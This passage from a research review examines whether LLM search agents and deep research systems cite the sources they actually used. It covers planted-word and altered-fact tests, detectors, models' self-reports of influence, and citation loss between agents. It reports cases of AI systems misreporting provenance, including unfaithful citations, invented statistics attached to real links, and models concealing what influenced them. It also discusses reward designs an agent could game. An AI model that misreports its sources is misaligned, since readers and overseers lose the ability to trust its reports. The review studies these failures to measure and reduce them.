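Abbas and colleagues add that the upper end of the original range comes from a condition meant to provoke the behavior, not to estimate how common it is. The same applies to the 14 percent. Khan and Bhuyan's control shows that the planted words caused those citations to move, but it doesn't measure how often a model cites the wrong source without planted text.

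### Search agents trained on correct answers

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If an agent can only score well by reading the documents it finds, it might also learn to cite the ones it used. Khan and Bhuyan tested this on three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model.

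The agents' rewards differed slightly. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) rewarded their agent only when its final answer exactly matched the reference answer. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a reward for sharing words with the reference answer and for using the right format. In *R-Search*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also had their agent quote its evidence. They gave the quotes to a model from a different family, and the agent received a higher reward if that model could answer correctly from them.

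R-Search's training therefore rewarded correct answers and gave an extra reward for evidence that supports the right answer. The extra reward doesn't depend on whether R-Search used that evidence, so an agent that already knew the answer could earn the full reward by finding a good quote afterwards.

The table gives the attributable rates for passages that the model hadn't cited.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
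|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the three agents cited significantly more faithfully than the base model. In the only statistically significant result among the twelve comparisons, R-Search did worse than the base model, with a rate 3.0 points higher on RAGTruth. Its rate was also higher on the other three collections, but those differences could be due to chance. This is far too little evidence to conclude that rewarding an agent for finding supporting text makes it more likely to cite text that merely looks supportive, because it comes from one agent and the effect weakened when Khan and Bhuyan counted citations in other ways.

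They estimate that the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. If training had halved the rate on Natural Questions from 14 to 7 percent, they would probably have noticed, but they could easily have missed a fall to 11 percent. For Search-R1 on those questions, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so a near-halving is barely possible. The estimates for RAGTruth are more precise and are compatible with at most a small improvement.

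The agents also worked under unfamiliar conditions. They had learned to run their own searches over several rounds, but here every model got the same five passages and had to answer at once. This made the comparison fair, since better searching could otherwise have been mistaken for better citing. It also means the experiment can't show how the agents cite when they choose their own sources. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The sentences it did write may have been the easier ones to cite.

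All four models have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than Command R+, and are much weaker than the models behind today's commercial agents. Larger models might follow the planted words less often because they read passages more carefully. Khan and Bhuyan also had no version of Qwen trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they can't separate the effects of the rewards and the extra training data.

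Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the test to training, by planting words during practice runs and penalizing the agent if its citation moves. This would take little compute, since a program can do the scoring without a second model. But an agent might learn only to ignore odd phrases at the end of a passage, where they always put the planted words. Its score would improve even if it still answered from memory and looked for a source afterwards. Varying where the words go would make the test harder to exploit, but wouldn't remove the problem.

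### What a moved citation shows

Once the words are planted, the passage does contain part of the claim. The plot summary already mentioned the Joker, and after the change it ended with "Heath Ledger plays the". A model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably treat that as support. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but haven't checked the moved citations by hand to see how often it applies.

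Wallat and colleagues tried to check whether their planted passages contained the claim. When Command R+ had cited a planted passage, they gave it that passage alone. It produced the original statement in 14 to 21 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 percent when given the passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most of the planted passages didn't contain the claim. Of the 273 passages that the model had judged relevant, 57 were enough on their own to produce the statement. Not counting those as unfaithful citations would lower the unfaithful rate from 57 to 45 percent.

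Even with the original passages, the statement failed to reappear more than half the time, which weakens the check. A failure to reappear is therefore poor evidence that a passage doesn't support the statement. Wallat and colleagues had expected a much sharper contrast, and they suggest that the model's wording may vary too much from run to run.

Command R+ cited the unrelated Nixon passage at a rate of 12 percent, compared with 57 percent for a passage on the right subject. The rates should have been similar if it had only matched words, which suggests that the subject also affected what it cited. Position may have contributed to the gap, however, because the unrelated passage was added at the end of the list and Command R+ tended to cite passages near the top. For Qwen, the corresponding rates on Natural Questions were 10.8 and 14.0 percent, so its citations seem to have depended mostly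 on matching words.

Even if a citation moves only because of matching words, the first citation may have been faithful. Qwen could have taken the answer from the article about Heath Ledger and cited it. In the second run, it could have taken the answer from the same article but attached the wrong number because two passages now contained similar wording. The test changes the model's input, so the second run doesn't show what happened in the first.

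A citation that does not move also proves little about whether the model used the source. A model that answers from memory but always cites the page that best supports its answer would ignore the planted words and pass the test every time. The 14 percent measures how often a few matching words can move a citation away from a passage that supports the claim. The true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

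To find out whether the agent took 42 cents from the price list, a researcher would have to change the price on the list, as Abbas and colleagues do with facts in retrieved passages. Researchers can also look inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that whether a small Llama model cites a document depends largely on matching names in the question and the document, which is consistent with the surface-matching explanation.

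Matching words can hide a wrong citation even when nobody planted them. A company's files may contain "42 cents a box" in the August price list, an email from May and the minutes of a November meeting. If the agent takes the price from the list but cites the minutes, a buyer who opens the minutes will find the right figure. Software that correctly copies the date of the cited document will then label the August price as November's. The price will look more recent than it is, so the buyer will have less reason to phone the supplier.

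## The altered-fact test of whether an answer came from memory

To find out where the 42 cents came from, a researcher can change every mention of it in the context to 45 and ask again. If the agent now answers 45, its answer depended on the list. If it still answers 42, it took the number from parametric memory.

Abbas and colleagues ran this test on six open models. Each model received a question with five retrieved passages and wrote an answer with citations. A program then looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It replaced the number throughout the passages with a false one, and the model answered the question again.

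One question was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The program changed the founding year in the passages from 1037 to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two passages that now gave 1866, so this counts as an answer from memory. When the program changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967, the same model wrote that it came out on June 29, 1967, which counts as an answer from the passages even though the date is absurd.

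The program normally moved dates by 18 to 40 years. It treated any year before 1600 as an ordinary number and multiplied it, so the Seljuk date moved by more than 800 years. The researchers left out questions that contained the number, because the model could have read it there. They also dropped the 19 to 24 percent of cases in which the new answer gave neither number.

An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" now said 2029, a model could take "2016" from the title, and the researchers would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory. Fixing this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's measured rate of answering from memory from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

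### Results for six models

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 of 70 (94%) |

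Among the Qwen models, the rate rose with size, probably because larger models have memorized more. The evidence for this rise comes mostly from the smallest and largest models, since the 3B and 7B models hardly differ. Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so size alone is a poor guide to how a commercial model would behave.

The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters gave citations for 89 to 100 percent of the answers that came from memory, about as often as for answers that came from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell from a missing citation that the model relied on memory.

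The rate also depended on how far the program moved the date.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the prompt contained example answers. It did so in 5.4 percent of cases with no examples and in 12.6 percent with four. Giving it ten passages instead of one made no clear difference.

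### What it means when a model keeps its answer

If a passage says the iPhone came out in 1967, a model should doubt it. Keeping the true date is good judgment, but the test counts it as a failure to use the source. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measure as one of resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the smallest change the best approximation to a measure of provenance, because a date that is off by three years is rarely implausible.

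Even when the model is right to reject the page's date, its citation is wrong. The reader sees 1037 next to a link to a page that gives 1866, with no indication that the dates differ.

The largest Qwen model did give such a hint in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, by stating both dates and objecting to the source. When the passages placed the last season of *Jersey Shore* in 2029, it repeated the date but added that "this could be an error in the provided information". Objections increased with the size of the change, from 43 cases at the smallest setting to 193 at the largest. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3 to 20 percent. A buyer would find "the price on the list is 45 cents, but I expected 42" more useful than either number alone.

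An answer that follows the altered passage is also hard to interpret. It shows that the passage can override the model's memory, but not that the passage supplied the original answer. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without passages for 220 of the claims, and it followed the altered passage in 191 of those. In the first run, its memory and the passage had agreed, so either might have been enough to produce the answer. The 8.2 percent therefore does not measure the share of everyday answers that come from memory, and that share could be higher.

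The test closely imitates a routine update to a source. If supplier A raises its price to 45 cents, the new list looks just like one that a researcher has edited. The results for the smallest change are probably the most relevant, since real updates are usually small.

Models are more likely to keep an old value for a widely published fact than for a supplier's private price. Of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B took from memory, 29 involved values it could give without seeing any passages. Its memory rate was 13.2 percent for such values and 2.9 percent for the rest. The Arizona deadline for fixing a ballot signature is a riskier case than the boxes, because a model may have read the old rule many times in training.

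### Why checking the source does not reveal memory

Companies often check citations with an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues tested whether a low score for support from the passages could identify the answers that came from memory. The score did no better than chance, and three other entailment models gave similar results.

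They argue that no such check could work, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use.

It doesn't explain the result of this experiment, in which the researchers had removed the original number from the passages. None of the 35 passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its answers from memory contained the number in the answer, while 96.5 percent of the passages it cited for its other answers did. A text search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the entailment model gave the answers from memory higher support scores on average (0.329 compared with 0.214). The experiment therefore mainly shows that these checkers overlook a wrong year in a passage on the right subject. A company that wants to check prices and dates should also have a program compare the numbers in the answer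 with those in the passage.

### Comparing word probabilities with and without the passages

Before writing each word, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Abbas and colleagues compared these probabilities at the disputed number, with and without the passages in the context. If a model already gives 1037 a probability close to 1 without the passages, it may well have answered from memory. If it gives 42 cents a low probability until the price list is added, the list probably affected the answer.

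They measured how well this worked by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a random claim from memory than to a random claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in probabilities at the disputed number | 0.79 |
| Change in probabilities over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
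| Contribution of individual passages | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Support according to an entailment model | 0.51 |

Most claims came from the passages, so even a fairly good method, with an AUROC of 0.79, raises many false alarms. At best, 45 percent of the claims it flagged came from memory. If a system flagged 20 citations at that rate, it would be right about 9 and wrong about 11, so it would mislabel more citations than if it had flagged none.

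Whether flagging is worthwhile also depends on the cost of each mistake. If missing a claim from memory costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, flagging pays when

share of flags that are right > 1 / (1 + *c*)

If a miss and a false flag cost the same, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half of the flags are right, and no model's flags were that accurate. If a miss costs three times as much as a false flag, the threshold falls to a quarter. Flagging then cut the total cost by 32 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, but by at most 7 percent for the other models. If a miss costs ten times as much, the threshold falls to 9 percent. For Qwen2.5-14B and Llama, the share of claims that came from memory is higher than that, so it makes sense for a buyer using either model to check every citation without a detector.

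The researchers also made the task easier by telling the detector which number to examine. When it had to score every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The method also needs word probabilities with and without the passages, and the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide those probabilities.

A more basic problem is that the method detects whether the model could have made a claim from memory, rather than whether it did. The AUROC was only 0.65 among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have made without the passages, which are the claims where a buyer most needs to know whether the model used them.

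Signals inside the model may do better. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers on hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They made sure that each training example had only one source available. To do this, they either removed from a Wikipedia passage a name that the model could produce from memory, or kept a name that it couldn't. The classifiers scored up to 0.96 on new examples of this kind, where 1 is perfect, and 0.77 to 0.81 on questions where the passage contradicted the model's memory.

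The classifier's score of 0.96 may partly reflect wording, because classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65. When memory and the passage could both supply the answer, the classifier attributed 87 percent of answers to the passage. Nobody can check this figure, because there is no way to establish which source the model used. To use this method, a company would need access to the model's internals and a separate classifier for each model.

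Using memory may not always be a bad sign. *FACTUM* (2026), which uses a model's internal activity to detect false citations, reports that strong activity in the part of the model usually associated with stored knowledge was correlated with correct citations.

### Removing a source instead of changing it

Researchers can also delete a document and see whether the answer changes. This works even if the document has no number to alter, but it can miss the document's influence when another document repeats the same fact. If the August price list and an email both give 42 cents, an agent that used the list will still answer 42 cents without it. Altering the price in both documents avoids this problem, because the old and new prices can't both be right.

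Abbas and colleagues found that deleting passages was a weak way to tell where an answer came from. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. They also ran ContextCite, an established method that removes many random combinations of text, on Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.51 with 64 combinations per claim, no better than guessing.

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) compared the documents a model cites with those that affect its output. They gave Qwen2.5-3B ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the question's creators had marked as evidence. The researchers then removed each document in turn and measured how much the answer's wording and citations changed.

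By their measure, one of the cited documents had little influence, while seven uncited ones had a lot. The researchers suggest that pages about other American filmmakers made the answer "American" more stable.

The numbers don't support much of a conclusion. The average influence score for the ten documents was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the lowest must have been at least 0.65. Removing almost any document led the model to reword most of its answer, so the cited document was weak only in comparison with the others. Testing whether the answer was still "yes" after each removal would have been more informative.

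This is also a single example. Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 questions, but switched off the deletion step because it would have required about eleven model runs per question. The large run does show that a system can cite the right documents and still answer incorrectly. Its citation score was 72 percent, but only 54 percent of its answers were correct.

### How Llama-3.1-8B decides to cite

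Models may attach citations by a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer, which would explain why answers from memory so often carry them. Van Dort and Heuss looked for that process inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model a one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for Uganda's capital. In a second run, they gave it a document about something else. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other, one piece at a time, and measured how much more likely the model became to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

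Many parts of the model contributed to its tendency to cite. Disrupting one important part could remove more than 60 percent of that tendency, but restoring a single part typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent. The word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was identical in both runs. The model had apparently marked the word internally as one that also appeared in the document.

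If a model cites a document because it read the answer there, its decision to cite should depend heavily on its internal representation of "Kampala". Van Dort and Heuss found that this representation was not among the most decisive factors. They also found that strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20 percent restored over 90 percent of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. Weakening other parts removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced the number of correct answers.

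Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering. This fits the altered-fact results for Llama, which gave 70 answers from memory and included citations in 66 of them. A passage about the Seljuk Empire shares a name with the question even when its date has been altered, and that may be enough to prompt a citation. But van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time. On questions that require several documents, the same adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

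### False passages and commercial models

Larger commercial models also sometimes keep their own answer when a passage contradicts it. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave six models passages that supported a false answer to a question about the news. They told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted.

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, gave the false answer to 43 percent of questions about events before the end of its training data and 92 percent of those about later events. For o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the figures were 34 and 81 percent. Knowing the right answer evidently made the models less likely to give the false one, but they still often gave it. The remaining answers didn't all come from memory, because the models could also decline to answer or make a different mistake.

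The instructions affected the answers as much as the models' knowledge did. Lai and Huang also tested a second instruction, which told the models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy and to use it as the main basis for their answer. On the earlier events, this raised the rate of false answers from 43 to 75 percent for GPT-5.1 and from 34 to 87 percent for o4-mini. Asked whom Joe Biden had nominated as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini answered correctly under the first instruction and gave the false name under the second. A memory rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate with another.

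Every model tested on the earlier events was more resistant to false passages when instructed to trust its own knowledge over a possibly misleading passage. The instruction barely reduced accuracy with true passages. It could be harmful for an agent that reads price lists, because a true update also contradicts the model's memory. Lai and Huang's later questions were about new events, so they don't show how often a model would reject a correct change to an old fact.

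### Asking models what influenced them

The simplest way to find out what an agent used is to ask it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer that question truthfully. They gave the model a user's guess, worded "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", and told it to end its answer with a line naming any information the answer depended on.

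They then asked the same question four times without the guess. If the model had answered X when the guess was included but gave X at most once in the four later attempts, they counted the guess as influential. If it gave X at least three times, they counted the guess as not influential. A truthful model would mention the guess in the first case and leave it out in the second.

| Model | Named the guess when it was influential | Named the guess when it wasn't | Balanced accuracy |
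|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates in the two cases, so a model that always or never names the guess scores 0.50. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven commercial models, and several scored close to chance. The guesses seldom changed these models' answers. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, are based on 126 influential cases from 1,708 questions.

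Models seem to credit documents and tools more readily than a user's guess, sometimes even when the source didn't affect the answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, named a web search result in 94 percent of the cases where the result had influenced its answer, but also in 49 percent of the cases where it hadn't. Zhou and colleagues put a neutral note in the instructions of eight of the commercial models, and six of them credited the note in 29 to 96 percent of the cases where it had made no difference. An agent may likewise name a price list as its source just because the list is in its context.

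Explaining the rule more precisely didn't solve this. Qwen3-8B still scored about 0.5 when told to name information only if the answer would change without it, and a larger Qwen model got worse.

Training helped much more. Zhou and colleagues took models' own answers, corrected only the final line to match the results of the repeated questions, and trained the models on them. Four small open models then scored 0.85 to 0.90 on user guesses, though a simple rule of naming the guess whenever the answer agrees with it already scores 0.76 to 0.89. That rule is useless on a harder test that counts only answers that agree with the guess. On this test, three of the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the questions.

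The training has to cover the kinds of source the agent will use. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on user guesses fell from 0.72 to 0.53 in its score for reporting its use of search results. Training a model to report the influence in its reasoning also did little for the reader, since it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer.

Other studies find that models underestimate how much their inputs influence their answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a Qwen model without such training predicted that a hint would change its answer to a multiple-choice question only 8.6 percent of the time, and it missed most of the real changes. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that read both images and text what they would answer without one of the two. In 52 of 64 comparisons using alternative wordings of the question, the answers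 changed more often than the models had predicted. *Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) found that models' written explanations often didn't reflect the evidence behind their decisions, and improved the explanations by adjusting the models' attention without retraining.

These results are a reason to rerun the agent when an order is important, as Zhou and colleagues recommend for high-stakes uses. Deleting each of sixty pages in turn would take sixty runs. But if the log holds the full context, the company can change 42 cents to 45 everywhere it appears there and rerun only the last step.

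## How citations are lost between the agents of a deep research system

Changing the price in the log and rerunning the last step is a good test if the same agent read the price list and wrote the recommendation. But in a deep research system, the agent that writes the report may have read only other agents' notes, and those agents may have dropped the source before the last step begins.

A deep research system answers a question by searching the web many times and writing a long report with citations. Searchers excerpt or summarize the pages that a search engine finds. Researchers combine these excerpts and summaries into notes, and an orchestrator hands out the research tasks and assembles the notes into the report. For a report on packaging suppliers, a researcher might note that supplier A "charges 42 cents a box, prices of 15 August" and cite the price list. The orchestrator could shorten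 this to "A is cheapest at 42 cents", omitting the date and the link.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to a game of telephone and describes a way to identify which agent lost or invented something.

### Judging each agent by its own inputs

The usual measure of citations in such reports is citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support. A low score doesn't show where the problem arose. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare each agent's output only with the text it received. They assume this text was accurate and correctly cited, so that an agent isn't blamed for mistakes in its input. They then check whether the agent adds nothing of its own, uses only input that has a citation, and passes the citations on.

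An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, takes one sentence of the output and looks for passages in the input that support it. It then checks for four errors in a fixed order and stops at the first one it finds.

- Hallucination: the input doesn't fully support the sentence. One researcher described commands for scheduling changes to a Google computing cluster, including options that don't appear in the Google manual it cited.
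- Reliance on uncited input: the sentence depends on a passage that has no citation. One orchestrator explained how some investment models show which data they pay attention to, and took this from a researcher's note that gave no source.
- Uncited output: the input had a citation and the agent left it out. One researcher cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders for the company's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator repeated the plan without the letter.
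- Insufficient citations: the agent cites something, but not every source that the sentence needs. One researcher wrote that a $1 billion investment in AI by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5 percent of its annual fee income, and cited a press release that gives only the first figure.

Hallucination here includes true statements that an agent took from parametric memory. In one case, an orchestrator writing about food safety in Japan added points that were not in its input. Some of them do appear on the page it cited, and Hirsch and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had information about the subject in its parametric memory.

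### Error rates by agent

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a widely used set of research tasks. They ran 20 of the tasks and sampled up to 10 sentences from each agent on each task, leaving out sentences that needed no citation. This gave 110 to 200 sentences per agent.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
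|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher (excerpts) | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | none | none |
| Reporter | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The planner drafts an outline, the reporter writes the chapters, and MS-Agent's orchestrator edits them. For excerpts, the judge checked only whether cutting the text from its page had removed necessary context.

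Agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest errors. MS-Agent's searcher summarizes each page separately, and the judge faulted one of its 110 sentences. AI-Q's searcher writes a single summary of the top three search results, and its error rate was 62 percent. The two searchers also run on different software, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

AI-Q's researcher had the highest error rate in its system, and 79 percent of its errors were hallucinations. More than half of its sentences contained something its input didn't support. The researcher runs on a small open model, Nemotron Nano. The orchestrator runs on the much stronger GPT-5.2, and only 31 percent of its errors were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and hallucinations made up most of the errors at every stage. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic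 and cited a source that doesn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model matters more than its place in the chain, but they didn't swap the models to test this.

### Where the errors in finished reports began

Much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report, so Hirsch and colleagues also worked backwards from sentences in the finished reports that weren't supported by their sources. If the orchestrator had handled a sentence correctly, they tested the agent that wrote the passage it was based on, and so on back to the original web page.

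In AI-Q's reports, 200 of 236 errors (84.7 percent) began at the orchestrator, 35 at the researcher and one at the searcher. The orchestrator's error rate was less than half the researcher's, but every sentence in the report passes through it. About 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and uncited output was the most common kind, at 48 percent.

The tracing method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator. If a researcher invents a price and the orchestrator repeats it without a link, the method records the missing link and stops before it reaches the researcher's mistake. The 84.7 percent is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator was the last agent to make a mistake. Researchers may have contributed to more than the other 15 percent.

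Citation recall was 58.7 percent for AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its agents' notes by internal codes that are useless to a reader, instead of citing web pages. A program could have replaced many of those codes with the links stored in the notes.

Errors that the orchestrator inherits can be harder to spot than missing links. In one AI-Q run, the searcher's summary included a promise that a new office of the US Space Force would add its tracking data to shared databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the promise and attached links to real articles about the office, and the orchestrator passed on both. By the method's standard, the researcher and the orchestrator worked correctly. In another case, the orchestrator reduced the invented cluster commands to a vague remark about scheduled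 limits, which makes the invention harder to recognize.

### How precise the figures are

To check the judge, graduate students labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labeled each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. The judge's labels matched theirs for 76 percent of the sentences. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 63 to 86 percent.

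An error rate could be off by as much as 24 points if all the judge's mistakes went in one direction. But some mistakes probably cancel out, and others only confuse two kinds of error, which leaves the total unchanged. The judge also can't be wrongly faulting a quarter of all sentences, since it faulted only one of MS-Agent's 110 page summaries. The 40-point gap between AI-Q's researcher and its orchestrator is therefore probably real, although its exact size is uncertain. The gap between the researchers in MS-Agent (46.6 percent) and TrajectoryKit (50.0 percent) is too small to show a real difference.

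### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One added the sentence "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's instructions. The other removed the researchers' notes and left the orchestrator with only the raw excerpts from the pages that the notes cited. AI-Q already attached these excerpts to the notes, so this change gave the orchestrator less to read.

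| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| With raw excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points and barely changed the quality of the reports. But each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so gains of this size could be due to chance. All three versions worked on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task might have given a clearer answer. Still, the changes require so little that a developer could reasonably make them on this evidence.

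After the instruction was added, uncited output fell from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70 to 60 percent of the total, so the share of the other two kinds grew. The orchestrator may have started adding links to sentences it used to leave without any, but not always every link they needed.

### Giving the source its own field

A developer can also give the source its own field, so that keeping it doesn't depend on an agent's wording. Cao and Dou (2026) tested this in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using chains of five agents running on small open models. They started each chain with a claim that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts, and each agent wrote a summary for the next. The agents passed on plain text in some chains and, in others, a form with fields for the claim, whether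 evidence supported it, its source, the evidence and its history.

| Chain | Same meaning after five agents, plain text | Same meaning after five agents, form |
|---|---|---|
| One model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

Part of the gain may come simply from having a field for the claim, which an agent can copy word for word. Cao and Dou didn't test the fields separately. Their agents also had no new evidence to combine, but combining evidence is most of a researcher's work in a deep research system.

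The agents sometimes damaged the form itself. In the chains with one model, they returned every field intact in 84 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the step. These figures compare each agent's output only with what that agent received. If the failures were independent and nothing repaired the damage, about 60 percent of the forms would get through all five steps intact. Ordinary software could avoid this loss by copying the source from step to step.

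*Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes a similar loss with privacy labels. An agent passes on a fact without the label that restricts who may see it, so the next agent shares the fact freely. A price can lose its as-of date in the same way. The paper recommends recording provenance in fixed fields and leaving a field empty when the software is unsure what belongs in it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) says that each important claim in a research report needs its own link to the evidence, and that a log of the agents' actions isn't enough.

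### Citing during or after writing

Agents could also write without citing and add citations at the end. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares this with citing during writing, mostly using a small Llama model. On one collection of general questions, the most elaborate method of citing afterwards found 75 percent of the reference citations, compared with 37 percent for the equivalent method of citing during writing. Human checkers found every claim supported in 78 percent of the answers cited afterwards and 69 percent of those cited during writing.

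Citing during writing was more accurate in a fact-checking test, at 94 percent compared with 75, but it covered only 27 percent of the reference citations, compared with 74. The 94 and 27 percent are hard to reconcile, because the paper's accuracy measure takes into account how many reference citations a method finds. Giving the model retrieved documents generally improved citations more than changing when the model added them.

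Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written for most high-stakes uses, but their scores don't penalize post-rationalization. If the link to the August price list is lost between two agents, the later search may attach the November minutes instead. It would be safer to use that search to check the links that came with the notes.

### Audits of commercial research agents

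Outsiders can't fully repeat Hirsch and colleagues' analysis on commercial products, because the companies don't publish complete logs of what their agents pass to one another. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) reconstructed as much as they could from what the products display on screen. They chose 100 tasks that were especially likely to cause mistakes, so their error rates are higher than users would normally see.

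| System | No retrieved source supports the claim | Only a source other than the cited one supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |

Claims in the second column are supported by something the system found, but they give the reader the wrong link. They made up between a third and just over half of each system's unsupported claims, so commercial products lose provenance too. Zhan and colleagues also found that the systems used documents from early searches much more than those from later ones, even when the later documents were more relevant. An agent that finds the August price list first might therefore give too little weight to a November list it finds later.

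Some agents never open most of the pages they cite. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19 percent of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2 percent. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. If "prices as of 15 August" is at the top of a page and the excerpt comes from the middle, an agent that reads only the excerpt won't see the date and can't report it.

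The same study measured how often reports draw stronger conclusions than their sources justify. An AI judge found a material overstatement in 29 percent of Luna's main claims and 61 percent of Sonnet 5's. Giving the models the full documents and telling them to match their claims to the evidence cut these rates to 12 and 25 percent. Neither step alone reduced them nearly as much. The judgments are fairly subjective, since a human annotator agreed with the judge on only 62 percent of the overstatements it flagged.

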